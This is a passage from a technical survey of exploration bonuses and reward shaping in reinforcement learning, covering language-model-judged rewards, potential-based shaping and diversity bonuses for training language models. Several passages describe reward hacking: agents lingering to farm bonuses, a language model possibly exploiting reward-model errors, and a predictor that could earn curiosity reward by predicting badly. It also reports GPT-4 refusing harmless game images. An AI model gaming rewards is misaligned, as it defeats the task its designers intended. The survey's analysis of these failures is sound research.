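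- The ranking version asks which of two messages is better and trains a network on the answers, as Motif does. It can therefore give larger rewards for better events.

Zheng and colleagues report that ONI matched Motif on a range of NetHack tasks with rare rewards, using only the experience the agent gathered during training. The method still depends on text captions, which most environments lack, though NetHack provides them.

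Judging events during training may also remove the need for Motif's message count. Counting works well in NetHack because the same messages recur, but it is difficult where no two observations are quite alike. In their 2024 study of language models as a source of rewards, Klissarov and colleagues removed the count and had the language model compare two short sequences of events instead of two single events. To replace the count, they instructed the model in the prompt to avoid sequences that contained repetition. Agents performed about as well as they had with the count.

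This worked only if the language model kept making new comparisons as the agent learned and the reward depended on recent history. When the comparisons came from a fixed set of recordings, performance collapsed, probably because the agent's behaviour no longer resembled anything in those recordings. The reward network needed the history because the current event alone doesn't show whether the agent has just done the same thing ten times.

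*MaestroMotif* (2024) extends the approach by training a set of skills for NetHack, each with its own reward from a language model's feedback. A user can then describe a task in words, and a higher-level policy combines the skills to carry it out, with rules for when each skill can start and when it ends. Motif gave its language model enough information for a generally useful bonus, but not enough for rewards specific to each skill.

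### What a vision-language model finds interesting

Most environments do not print messages about what has happened, so *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) applied Motif's procedure to images. It showed GPT-4 pairs of images, asked which was more interesting, and trained a network to score images in line with GPT-4's answers. Each comparison cost about $0.002, so 200,000 would cost about $400.

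The images came from Plan2Explore, an earlier exploration method that seeks out situations whose outcomes its networks can't yet predict reliably. Like DLLM, SENSEI uses a world model, which it also trains to predict how interesting a situation will be, so the agent can judge imagined situations without producing images of them.

The exploration bonus has two parts:

r_bonus = a × r_interest + b × r_uncertainty

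Here r_interest is the predicted interest of a situation, and r_uncertainty is how much eight networks disagree about what will happen next. The weights a and b depend on where the agent is. In one test task, a is 1 and b is 0.1 until the predicted interest reaches the top tenth of recent values. The weights then change to 0.3 and 1, so the agent first heads for something interesting and then tries actions whose results it can't yet predict.

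Both parts were necessary. In the KeyChest task, the agent had to find a key and use it to open a chest. With r_interest alone, it often carried the key to the chest but then hovered there without opening it. GPT-4 had judged standing at the chest with the key to be interesting, so the agent could keep earning the bonus there, whereas opening the chest would have ended the episode and the bonuses. This resembles the agent at the light switch in the corridor. Motif reduces the reward each time the same message appears, but SENSEI has no messages to count and instead relies on uncertainty to get the agent to try something new.

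The researchers tested SENSEI in MiniHack, a set of small tasks built from NetHack, and in Robodesk, where a simulated robot arm can handle objects on a desk. None of the agents received a task reward while exploring. In both MiniHack tasks, SENSEI's agents picked up keys, used them and completed the task more often than Plan2Explore's. In Robodesk, SENSEI's agents interacted more with most of the objects. The Plan2Explore agent mostly stretched out its arm, while an agent trained with RND mostly moved its arm around the middle of the desk and hit buttons.

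Sancaktar and colleagues also kept the world model that SENSEI had learned in 500,000 steps of exploration in MiniHack, and used it to train a new policy on the task reward. This policy learned faster than one that started with Plan2Explore's world model or from scratch. They also compared SENSEI with PPO, which has no world model. In the task that was harder for PPO, it needed more than 20 million steps to succeed consistently, and they put SENSEI's advantage there at roughly a factor of a hundred. World models account for part of that gap, so the comparison with Plan2Explore is a better measure of what GPT-4's judgements contributed.

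The researchers still gave GPT-4 a good deal of help. The Robodesk prompt listed what should count as interesting, such as holding an object or opening a drawer. Agents handled objects about as often when GPT-4 wrote its own description of the scene, so the list was not essential. But the researchers also used the simulator's internal data to select image pairs that contrasted interesting and dull behaviour. They showed GPT-4 each pair from two camera angles and kept only the 70% for which it gave the same answer both times.

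The researchers also had to change the MiniHack images. GPT-4 sometimes refused to process images of the usual character, possibly because its horned helmet looked demonic, so they replaced the character with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. GPT-4 also mistook the stairs at the entrance for the exit, so they removed those stairs.

### Using comparisons to choose a target

Motif and SENSEI both train a reward on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. GoalLadder, described earlier, uses the answers only to choose a goal image for the agent.

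GoalLadder's agents succeeded about twice as often as those trained with the best alternative, RL-VLM-F. That method works much like Motif, but it asks a vision-language model which of two images is closer to completing a stated task. RL-VLM-F managed the three easiest tasks and struggled with the rest. Zakharov and Whiteson attribute this to errors in the model's answers and to having too few answers, since they allowed both methods the same number of queries. RL-VLM-F might have done better with more queries. Each method was also run only three times per task.

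GoalLadder needed about 4,500 queries to learn each robot task. PEBBLE, a method that trains a reward on comparisons, needed about 15,000 on the same tasks, even though its comparisons came from the true task reward and so contained no mistakes. GoalLadder needs fewer queries because it learns how similar images are from all the agent's experience, without asking the vision-language model about most of it.

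In one task, opening a drawer, GoalLadder's agents even did better than agents trained on the true task reward. Some of the agents trained on the true reward learned to reach for the drawer but not to pull the handle, so a hand-written reward can also lead an agent to stop halfway.

GoalLadder requires a task whose completion is visible in a single image. It could suit opening a drawer, but not surviving for a thousand turns. SENSEI and Motif have no fixed final image, so they are better suited to open-ended exploration.

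### Similarity and preference compared

The 2024 study by Klissarov and colleagues tested preference rewards and similarity rewards in the same environments, and found that preference rewards did best and similarity rewards did worst. Llama 3 made the comparisons in Wordle, NetHack and the web tasks, where the observations were text. PaliGemma, a vision-language model, made them in the robot tasks, where the observations were images. The researchers ran each test ten times.

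The researchers encoded text with a small BERT network designed to compare sentences, the same type that Du and colleagues used in ELLM, so the choice of text encoder does not explain the poor results for similarity. But the study does not test ELLM, because the researchers compared every observation with one fixed description of the overall goal, while ELLM uses small goals that change as the agent acts.

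A preference reward can encourage early steps that a reward for similarity to a distant goal may miss. In a small grid world, for example, an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal square. The preference reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. An agent trained on this reward learned the task in a fraction of the time it took with only the task reward at the goal. Similarity to the final goal may give the agent little reason to fetch the key, because a description of the agent holding a key may have little in common with a description of the final square.

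Preferences between events also correlated with the return an agent could expect from each situation. In Wordle, where the researchers could program a nearly perfect player, the correlation with that player's expected return was almost perfect. Averaged over the four kinds of environment, agents trained on preferences scored 89.9, and agents trained on human-designed rewards scored 86.3. The average for preferences includes robot results obtained after the researchers gave PaliGemma extra training.

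The language models could judge events usefully even when they could not predict them. A model asked to write out the next observation in NetHack was right 0% of the time. GPT-4o also performed poorly when it chose the actions itself in NetHack, Wordle and the robot tasks, although it matched the preference method on the web tasks. These results support Motif's premise that judging outcomes is easier than producing them.

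But a model can judge events well only if it understands the environment. When the researchers changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, the model's preferences correlated very poorly with the best player's expected return. In a robot task of sweeping an object into a hole, agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time. Agents improved significantly after the researchers trained PaliGemma on only about 100 images from the task, with captions written by GPT-4o.

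## Whether a bonus changes what the best policy is

Adding a bonus to the task reward can change which policy is best, as the light switch did in the corridor. Suppose an agent must take 20 steps before the move that earns a task reward of 10, and the discount factor is 0.99. The reward is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰ now, or about 8.2. The agent can instead flip a switch beside it, earning a bonus of 0.1 each time. Flipping the switch forever has a return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, so the best policy under the combined reward never finishes the task.

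If the switch gives its bonus only once, the agent gains nothing by staying. A single flip delays the goal by one step and lowers its value by about 0.08, so a bonus of 0.1 still makes the flip worthwhile. If the detour took two steps, the loss would be about 0.16, and the best policy would ignore the switch. ELLM's once-per-episode filter therefore limits how far a bonus can divert the agent but doesn't rule out detours. ELLM's bonuses are close to 1, and in this example a bonus of that size at full weight would make a detour of about twelve steps worthwhile.

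### A bonus that cancels out

The classic case of such a loop is a simulated bicycle from 1998. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts that the agent got extra reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward without reaching the goal. Circling increases the agent's total reward if it gains reward for each metre towards the goal and loses none for riding away.

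Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. The agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays it back when it leaves. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up as follows:

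[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, as in any telescoping sum. For an episode of N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the bonus doesn't change which policies are best.

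In the corridor with the lamp, suppose the potentials of squares 0, 1 and 2 are their true values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the lamp's potential is 0. An agent that walks straight to the lamp receives bonuses of 0, 0 and −1, which total −0.81 after discounting. An agent that goes one square forward, one back and then straight to the lamp receives 0, −0.171, 0, 0 and −1, which also total −0.81 after discounting. Because the totals are equal, the direct walk's return is still about 0.15 higher.

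The bonus still makes the task easier to learn. Every correct move now has a combined reward of 0 and a step back has a combined reward of −0.171, so the agent can recognise a mistake at once instead of waiting to see when it reaches the lamp. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, note that Ng and colleagues recommended using true values as potentials and found that this sped up learning in a grid world. A designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate, based for example on the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed.

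*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy optimal. Such a bonus can be harmless in some environments, but there is no general guarantee that it will be.

### The conditions

The cancellation depends on several details that are easy to get wrong in a program:

- The program must add the bonus to the task reward and leave that reward in place.
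- The bonus must use the same discount factor as the return.
- The potential must depend on the state, and not on the action the agent is about to take.
- The potential must be zero wherever an episode can end.

The discount factor matters because a plain difference in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), equals the correct bonus, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). With γ = 0.99, the agent receives an extra 1% of the new state's potential at every step. If it stays forever in a state with a potential of 1, these extra rewards add up to a discounted total of 1. The version of MineCLIP that rewards the change in probability from one frame to the next has this flaw.

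The ending matters because the agent can often choose where an episode ends. Suppose the corridor had an exit beside square 0 with a potential of 2. Leaving at once would add 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the agent's return, more than the 0.81 it could earn by walking to the lamp. Grześ corrected this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, wherever the agent is.

Later work relaxed the remaining conditions. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may also vary with time. *BAMDP Shaping* goes further and lets it depend on the agent's whole history h:

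F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1))

The potential φ can then measure what the agent has learned as well as where it is. *BAMDP Shaping* gives the number of different states visited as a simple example. In the corridor, let φ be 0.1 for each square visited, with γ = 0.9. Entering a second square earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08. If the agent then stays within those two squares, it loses 0.02 per step.

### Why ELLM's reward lacks this form

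ELLM gives the agent a bonus for achieving a suggested goal and never subtracts it later, so the total bonus depends on how many suggested goals the agent achieves. The best policy under the combined reward may therefore be one that achieves more of those goals at the expense of the task.

A potential-based bonus would not work in ELLM's pretraining, however. That phase has no task reward, so every policy would have the same return, −Φ(s₀), whether the agent chopped trees or stood still. The bonus is the objective during pretraining and is meant to make some policies better than others. The theorem is relevant when the agent receives the bonus and the task reward together, as in DLLM.

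A designer could then define a state's potential as its similarity to the current goal, but the goal may change at every step. Suppose standing beside a tree has a potential of 0.9 while the goal is "chop tree". The agent receives γ × 0.9 on arriving. The language model then changes the goal to "drink water", which lowers the potential of the same place to 0.1. The agent loses only 0.1 when it leaves, so with γ = 0.99 its net gain is about 0.79. If the goals depend on what is in view, the agent may be able to repeat this gain by turning towards the tree and away again.

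The terms cancel again if the program updates the goal before it computes the bonus. It then adds the new goal's potential for the state the agent has just entered, and subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves. The potential is then a function of a larger state that includes the current goal. Bahrpeyma makes a similar distinction between a fixed rule whose input changes, such as the current step of a plan, and a rule that is revised during training. ELLM's cached answers are closer to a fixed rule, since the same caption always leads to the same suggestions. Retraining the language model or the captioner would revise the rule.

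Revising the potential causes a further problem for algorithms like DQN, which learn repeatedly from stored steps. A stored bonus computed from an earlier potential may not cancel against one computed from the current potential. Bahrpeyma finds little theory on how changing bonuses interact with stored experience or with neural networks that estimate returns.

### Paying the bonus back at the end

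Designing a good potential takes work, so Forbes and colleagues looked for a way to convert an existing bonus automatically. Their first method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode and then subtracts everything it has paid. If F₀, F₁, … are the original bonuses and the episode has N steps, the last one becomes

F′ = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

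Dividing a bonus by a power of γ before deducting it later offsets the discount on the deduction. For example, let γ be 0.9 and suppose a four-step episode has a single bonus of 0.1, on the first step. The deduction on the last step is 0.1 / 0.9³, or about 0.137. Discounted back to the first step, its value is 0.1, the same as the bonus.

The proof relies on the fact that almost any bonus is already a difference in potential. Let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. By definition, F_t = U_t − γU_(t+1), which is Ng's formula with −U_t as the potential. The program never has to compute U_t, because it only adds the bonus F_t to the reward. The remaining problem is the potential at the end of the episode, which the final deduction corrects.

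With that charge included, the bonuses and charges still to come at step t have a discounted total of

−(F₀/γᵗ + F₁/γᵗ⁻¹ + … + F_(t−1)/γ)

If an action's value counts only bonuses the agent has already received, those bonuses don't change which action is best. The next action can't alter them, so they add the same amount to the value of every available action. This proof assumes that a bonus never depends on actions the agent takes later. RND and ELLM's reward both satisfy this assumption, since ELLM's reward depends only on the current action and what the agent has already achieved. An empowerment bonus violates it, because empowerment measures how much influence the agent's future actions could have.

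Even if a later deduction always cancels the bonus, the bonus leads the agent to explore during training until the agent has learned to predict the deduction. Forbes and colleagues put the deduction far from the behaviour that incurred it so that the agent would take longer to discover that the bonus is worthless in the long run.

This delay can also mislead the agent. Most exploration bonuses are positive, so the agent receives a large penalty at the last step and may learn to avoid places where episodes tend to end, including the goal. A normalised version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus at every step, which brings the expected penalty close to zero.

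Generalised reward matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward. Each bonus must be subtracted exactly once, adjusted for discounting, and never before the agent receives it. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policies can be written this way. In their experiments, they subtracted each bonus D steps after the agent received it or at the end of the episode, whichever came first. With γ = 0.99 and D = 10, a bonus of 0.1 leads to a subtraction of about 0.11 ten steps later. A delay of zero cancels the bonus immediately, and a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM.

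### Tests in small worlds

The main test was a MiniGrid puzzle in which the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The exploration bonus was α/n, where n counted the agent's visits in that episode to the same square, with or without the key. This gives the agent a reason to dawdle. If it has been on a square n times and finishing the task is worth 1, waiting for one more step pays when

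α/(n + 1) > 1 − γ

With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, this holds on the first three visits to a square. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it never holds. The table shows results for the first setting, where the bonus distorts the task most. An agent counted as converged if it reliably reached the goal before the 640-step limit.

| Reward added to the task reward | Training steps to converge | Average steps per episode at the end |
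|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Original bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay of 10 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, delay of 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, delay of 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The original bonus helped agents solve the puzzle, but they took far more steps than necessary. GRM removed most of the extra steps, and with a delay of ten steps it also made learning about five times as fast. The reported variation is between 16 processes running in parallel, so the experiment gives little indication of how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

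All six converted bonuses have the same best policies, yet agents never reached a solution with one of them, and with another they took about 51 steps, compared with 36 for others. Forbes and colleagues explain part of the difference by how soon each bonus is subtracted from the agent's later reward. With a delay of one step, an agent that stays where the bonus is roughly constant at F receives F − F/γ, a small loss. It therefore gains from entering a novel region but loses by staying to explore it. A long delay avoids this, but the agent may take too long to learn that the bonus doesn't matter.

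In a second test, agents walked along a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. The task was easy without a bonus, and the researchers wanted to see whether RND would distract the agents. Agents without a bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes, while agents with RND needed around 4,000 to earn similar rewards. The normalised conversions of RND removed most of this delay. The researchers expected a longer cliff to show the benefits of exploration bonuses, but agents without a bonus were again among the best. The cliff tests therefore show that conversion can reduce the harm a bonus does, but they don't show that it keeps a bonus useful on a hard task.

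### What happened in Montezuma's Revenge

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the conversions on tasks where exploration is essential. PBIM applied to RND never earned any task reward in Montezuma's Revenge. The theory relies on powers of γ that become enormous in a long game. With γ = 0.99, the penalty after 1,000 steps for a bonus from the first step is about 23,000 times the size of that bonus, and it prevented further learning. GRM worked best with a delay of one step, but it still did significantly worse than ordinary RND, which has no guarantee.

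The same paper proposes ADOPS, which changes a bonus only when it would reverse a decision. The method uses two sets of estimates, one for future task reward and one for future bonuses. V_task and V_bonus are the returns the current policy can expect from a state, and Q_task is the task return if the agent first takes a particular action. ADOPS then computes

gap = (V_task + V_bonus) − (Q_task + F + γV_bonus(s′))

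If an action is worse than the current policy for the task but looks at least as good once bonuses are included, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse. If the action is at least as good for the task but looks worse with bonuses, ADOPS raises the bonus by enough to close the gap.

Suppose the current policy's expected return is 6 from the task and 2 from bonuses, a total of 8. Another action would bring 5 from the task, an immediate bonus of 1 and later bonuses worth 2.5, a total of 8.5. The gap is 8 − 8.5 = −0.5, so ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus to just under 0.5. The action still earns a bonus, but the extra bonuses no longer outweigh the lost task reward.

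PBIM and GRM make the total bonus independent of the agent's choices. ADOPS allows that total to vary as long as the best actions stay the same, and it works without a fixed end to the episode. Its proof assumes that the estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy that a small change would clearly improve. The estimates are poor early in a game with rare rewards. An agent that has found no task reward may rate every action as equally good for the task. ADOPS would then raise the bonus for dull actions until they looked as attractive as the average.

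A variant called ADOPES avoids this by introducing the correction gradually during training. It was the best method tested and significantly outperformed RND in a comparison of 20 runs each. All versions of ADOPS beat the earlier policy-preserving methods.

Forbes and colleagues also describe EIPO, a 2022 method by Chen and colleagues based on constrained optimisation. It automatically increases the weight of the bonus when the agent needs to explore and reduces it otherwise. EIPO requires extra networks and does not guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

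### Language similarity as a potential

In *Reward-Zero*, the 2026 method tested earlier on images of robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe the similarity between a scene and a written goal as a potential Φ. The agent's reward is

r = r_base + β × A(Φ) × (1 + max(0, Φ_t − Φ_(t−1)))

where A(Φ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(Φ − τ))) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the threshold τ. The base reward r_base can be the similarity itself or its change since the previous step.

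Neither version of this reward meets the theorem's conditions. If r_base is the similarity itself, the agent receives it at every step, like the 0.1 from the switch. If r_base is the change in similarity, the discount factor is missing. The second part of the formula rewards the agent for staying close to the goal, adds more when it moves closer, and subtracts nothing when it moves away.

With the suggested settings of β = 0.5, k = 10 and τ = 0.7, an agent that holds the similarity at 0.8 earns about 0.37 per step from the second part alone. If γ is 0.99 and the episode never ends, the discounted total is about 37. If completing the task ends the episode, a robot might therefore earn more by stopping just before it finishes.

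The penalty for resembling the episode's first image does not break the theorem's conditions, because that image stays the same throughout the episode and could be included in the state. To meet the conditions, the designers would have to drop the completion term, set the bonus to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and set the potential to zero at the end of each episode.

The reward lacks the guarantee, but when Zhang and colleagues added it to a hand-written reward for a four-legged robot that had to reach a target, success rates rose. A weight β of 0.1 worked better than 0.05 or 0.2. A potential-based bonus can also need tuning to help an agent learn, but its weight doesn't affect which policies are best.

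### Removing the bonus or showing it as advice

Designers can also use an ordinary bonus and remove it before training ends. PIES, a 2022 method by Behboudian and colleagues, multiplies the bonus by a weight that falls steadily from 1 to 0. Once the weight reaches 0, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the bonus can no longer change the best policy. The agent then needs enough remaining training to correct any bad habits, and it must still be able to find the task reward without the bonus.

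Forbes and colleagues applied PIES to RND in Montezuma's Revenge, reducing the bonus to zero by halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. This resembles the collapse in Crafter when Du and colleagues removed ELLM's bonus. The agents may have done well early because PIES gave them a smaller bonus than ordinary RND during that period. Agents also learned faster when Forbes and colleagues halved the initial weight in ADOPES.

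A language model's suggestions can instead be added to the agent's observations, with no reward for following them. The agent can ignore the suggestions, so every policy it could follow before is still available and earns the same task reward. The best available policy therefore can't get worse, and it may get better if the suggestions contain information the agent couldn't otherwise observe.

This protects the task better than a bonus does, but it gives the agent no reason to follow good advice until doing so has led to a task reward. On the harder puzzles in *Words as Beacons*, showing the agent the subgoals without rewarding it for reaching them was not enough.

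This guarantee holds only if the agent is free to ignore the advice. For example, while SGRL blocks actions unrelated to the current goal, the agent may be unable to follow the best policy.

### What the theorem leaves open

A guarantee about the best policy matters only if the agent gets close to that policy, and the choice of potential can affect whether it does. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, adding a potential-based bonus produces the same updates as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of each action's return. A good potential therefore acts like a good first guess, while a bad one starts the agent with wrong estimates that it must correct. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, the agent may never find enough reward to correct them.

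A similarity score with many false positives can still waste training time after a designer turns it into a proper potential. The agent can no longer gain from circling a misleading state forever, but it may visit that state many times before it learns that doing so doesn't help.

Under the theorem, a potential-based bonus doesn't change which policies are best for the task reward as written, even if the reward's designers would reject some of them. In NetHack, such a bonus would not have changed the value of the hallucinated-oracle exploit relative to any other policy, although it might have changed how likely the agent was to discover it.

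## Exploration bonuses when the agent is itself a language model

In most of the methods so far, a language model suggests goals or judges events while a smaller network chooses the actions. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models themselves to write better answers, solve mathematics problems and operate software. A bonus then has a different purpose, which is to keep the model's outputs varied. The model already favours sensible actions before this training begins, but the training tends to make its outputs more alike.

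### Text as a sequence of actions

In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain how a language model's writing fits the framework of states and actions. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and an episode is one complete response. The model usually receives a reward only at the end, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

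A language model may have 128,000 tokens to choose from at each step, compared with 260 actions in the enlarged version of Crafter. An agent that picked tokens at random would almost never write a sentence, let alone solve a problem. Pretraining on text removes this difficulty because the model starts with a policy that gives most of its probability to plausible continuations.

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that earned a reward, so a model's responses become more similar. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this by having models write ten summaries of the same text and calculating the share of short word sequences that were distinct. For the small model Gemma-2B, the share fell from 0.40 before reinforcement learning to 0.21 after.

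Less variety makes a model less useful for tasks such as writing stories. It also limits what the model can learn, because a model that always tries the same approach gets no reward on problems where that approach fails. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@1 towards the level the original model could reach with many attempts, but not beyond it. An exploration bonus is therefore meant to keep a model's responses varied and, ideally, help it solve problems the original model never solves.

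### Rewarding less predictable wording

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores from a reward model, a network that has learned which responses people prefer. Sun and colleagues add a prediction-error bonus to this score. A small network looks at the text so far and the chosen token, then predicts an encoding φ of the text that results. The bonus is

r_bonus = 0 if the token is among the model's k most probable choices, and ½‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖ otherwise

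where s′ is the text with the new token added and φ̂(s′) is the prediction. The main experiments used k = 1. Suppose the model is completing "The cat sat on the" and gives "mat" the highest probability. Choosing "mat" earns no bonus, while choosing "sofa" earns one that shrinks as the network gets better at predicting such text. About 20% of tokens qualified.

The table shows results for summarising texts. Diversity is again the share of distinct word sequences, and quality is the reward model's score.

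| Model | Diversity before RLHF | Diversity after RLHF | Diversity after RLHF with bonus | Quality after RLHF | Quality after RLHF with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.404 | 0.213 | 0.284 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.358 | 0.118 | 0.136 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.367 | 0.172 | 0.242 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.354 | 0.228 | 0.292 | 3.33 | 3.49 |

The bonus restored between about 8% and 51% of the diversity that RLHF had removed, without lowering the quality score. However, the score came from the same reward model used to train the language model, so it could be high even if the language model was exploiting that reward model's mistakes. A separate test is somewhat reassuring because, after training on a different dataset, all four models scored higher with the bonus than without it when GPT-4 graded their answers to general questions.

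In Gemma-2B's summaries, the bonus restored 37% of the lost diversity in word sequences but only about 18% of the lost diversity in meaning, measured by the average cosine similarity between the summaries' embeddings.

Sun and colleagues also tried giving the bonus at more tokens, chosen at random. When every token received the bonus, Gemma-2B's diversity stayed about the same as with the original 20%, but its quality score fell from 0.95 to 0.88, slightly below the 0.90 of ordinary RLHF. Many tokens have few plausible alternatives, such as "States" after "the United", so a bonus there can encourage little useful variety. But giving the bonus at five times as many tokens may also have increased its total size, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop in quality came from the bonus's placement and how much from its size.

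### Rewarding new ways to be right

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, reward variety only among correct answers. Their method builds on GRPO, a common training algorithm that has the model answer the same problem several times and compares the results. If answer i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

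ExTra compares the embedding z of each answer with the embeddings z′ of recent correct answers to the same problem and of the other answers in the group:

r_bonus = 1 − max cos(z, z′) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

It then adds β × r_bonus to the advantage, so the model can learn even from an easy problem. If all six answers are correct and β is 1, a familiar answer with a highest similarity of 0.9 now has an advantage of 0.1, while an unusual one with a highest similarity of 0.4 has 0.6.

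The requirement that the answer be correct, called the correctness gate, matters most on hard problems. If one answer in a group of six is right, its advantage is 2.24 and each wrong answer's is −0.45. The next table adds invented similarities, with β = 1.

| Answer | Highest similarity | Advantage without bonus | With gated bonus | With ungated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 | 2.24 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
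| Wrong, but familiar | 0.8 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Wrong and very strange | 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |

Without the gate, the strange wrong answer has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. If all six answers were wrong, the ungated bonus would be the only signal, and the model would learn to give unusual wrong answers. With the gate, an error in the similarity score can change the reward for correct answers but can't give a wrong answer a bonus.

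Even with the gate, the bonus can change which policy is best. A simpler version of the bonus adds β times an answer's novelty to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Suppose a reliable method is right 95% of the time and has a novelty of 0.1, while a risky one is right 50% of the time and has a novelty of 0.8. With β = 1, the average reward is 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.05 for the reliable method and 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.90 for the risky one. With β = 5, the averages are 1.43 and 2.50, so the model gets more reward by using the less accurate method.

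Hu and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the weight. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and averaged its results over six sets of mathematics problems. All the versions in this table also used ExTra's second technique, described below.

| Weight β | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

Plain GRPO reached 47.1% and 66.4%, so a moderate bonus helped and a large one hurt. The second technique is for problems where every answer is wrong. It picks a partial solution that the model wrote with low uncertainty and has the model continue from there, much as Salimans and Chen started their Montezuma's Revenge agent partway through the game. Used alone, this technique raised pass@1 slightly and lowered pass@16. The novelty bonus alone reached 51.1% and 70.6%, and accounts for most of the improvement.

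Some of the largest gains come from a few problems. ExTra raised pass@16 by 20 points on the AIME24 competition set, which corresponds to six of the set's 30 problems. With another model, Nemotron-1.5B, the average gains over GRPO were only 1.0 point in pass@1 and 2.6 points in pass@16.

These results support rewarding novelty among correct answers, but Hu and colleagues rely on argument to justify the gate itself. Their main tests of the bonus kept the gate in place and varied the bonus's weight and how they measured novelty.

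### Rewarding wrong predictions

*What You Think Is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents GLANCE, a method for training a vision-language model that chooses actions based on images. At each turn, the model describes what it sees, reasons about it, predicts the next state in words and chooses an action. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, it might predict that a push will bring a box into the same row as its target.

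A small network called the projector turns the model's internal representation of this prediction into an image embedding ŷ. An image encoder computes the embedding y of what the model actually sees next. The bonus, before weighting, is

r_bonus = ‖ŷ/|ŷ| − y/|y|‖² = 2 − 2cos(ŷ, y)

The bonus is a cosine similarity with the sign reversed. A similarity of 0.9 between prediction and image gives a bonus of 0.2, while 0.5 gives 1.0. The same prediction error also trains the projector and the model's image encoder, so the bonus falls as predictions improve.

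The projector learned so quickly that the bonus almost disappeared while the agent still had much to explore. Li and colleagues call this "curiosity drain". When the error stops changing for a while, their program resets the projector to random values, which raises the bonus again even in familiar places. In the reported training run, success rose after each reset, and agents trained without resets did worse later.

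The tests covered two grid puzzles, navigation, a robot arm and copying images in code, all with a model of 3 billion parameters. When the agents received rewards only for the task and for correctly formatted answers, GLANCE raised the overall score from 0.76 to 0.80. With an extra reward from a language model that judged the agent's reasoning, GLANCE raised the score from 0.81 to 0.86. The paper's text describes the 0.86 as a sparse-reward result, but its results table lists it under dense reward.

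Li and colleagues suggest that the bonus can stand in for the judge's reward, but in Sokoban it made up for only a small part of that reward's effect. Removing the judge's reward from agents without GLANCE lowered their success rate from 0.79 to 0.63, and adding GLANCE in its place raised the rate to 0.67.

Because the same model writes the prediction and chooses the action, the agent could earn a larger bonus by predicting badly, without visiting anything unfamiliar. A judge that rewards accurate reasoning should discourage this, and the better task results suggest that this behaviour did not dominate training. But success rates alone can't show whether the bonus made some predictions worse.

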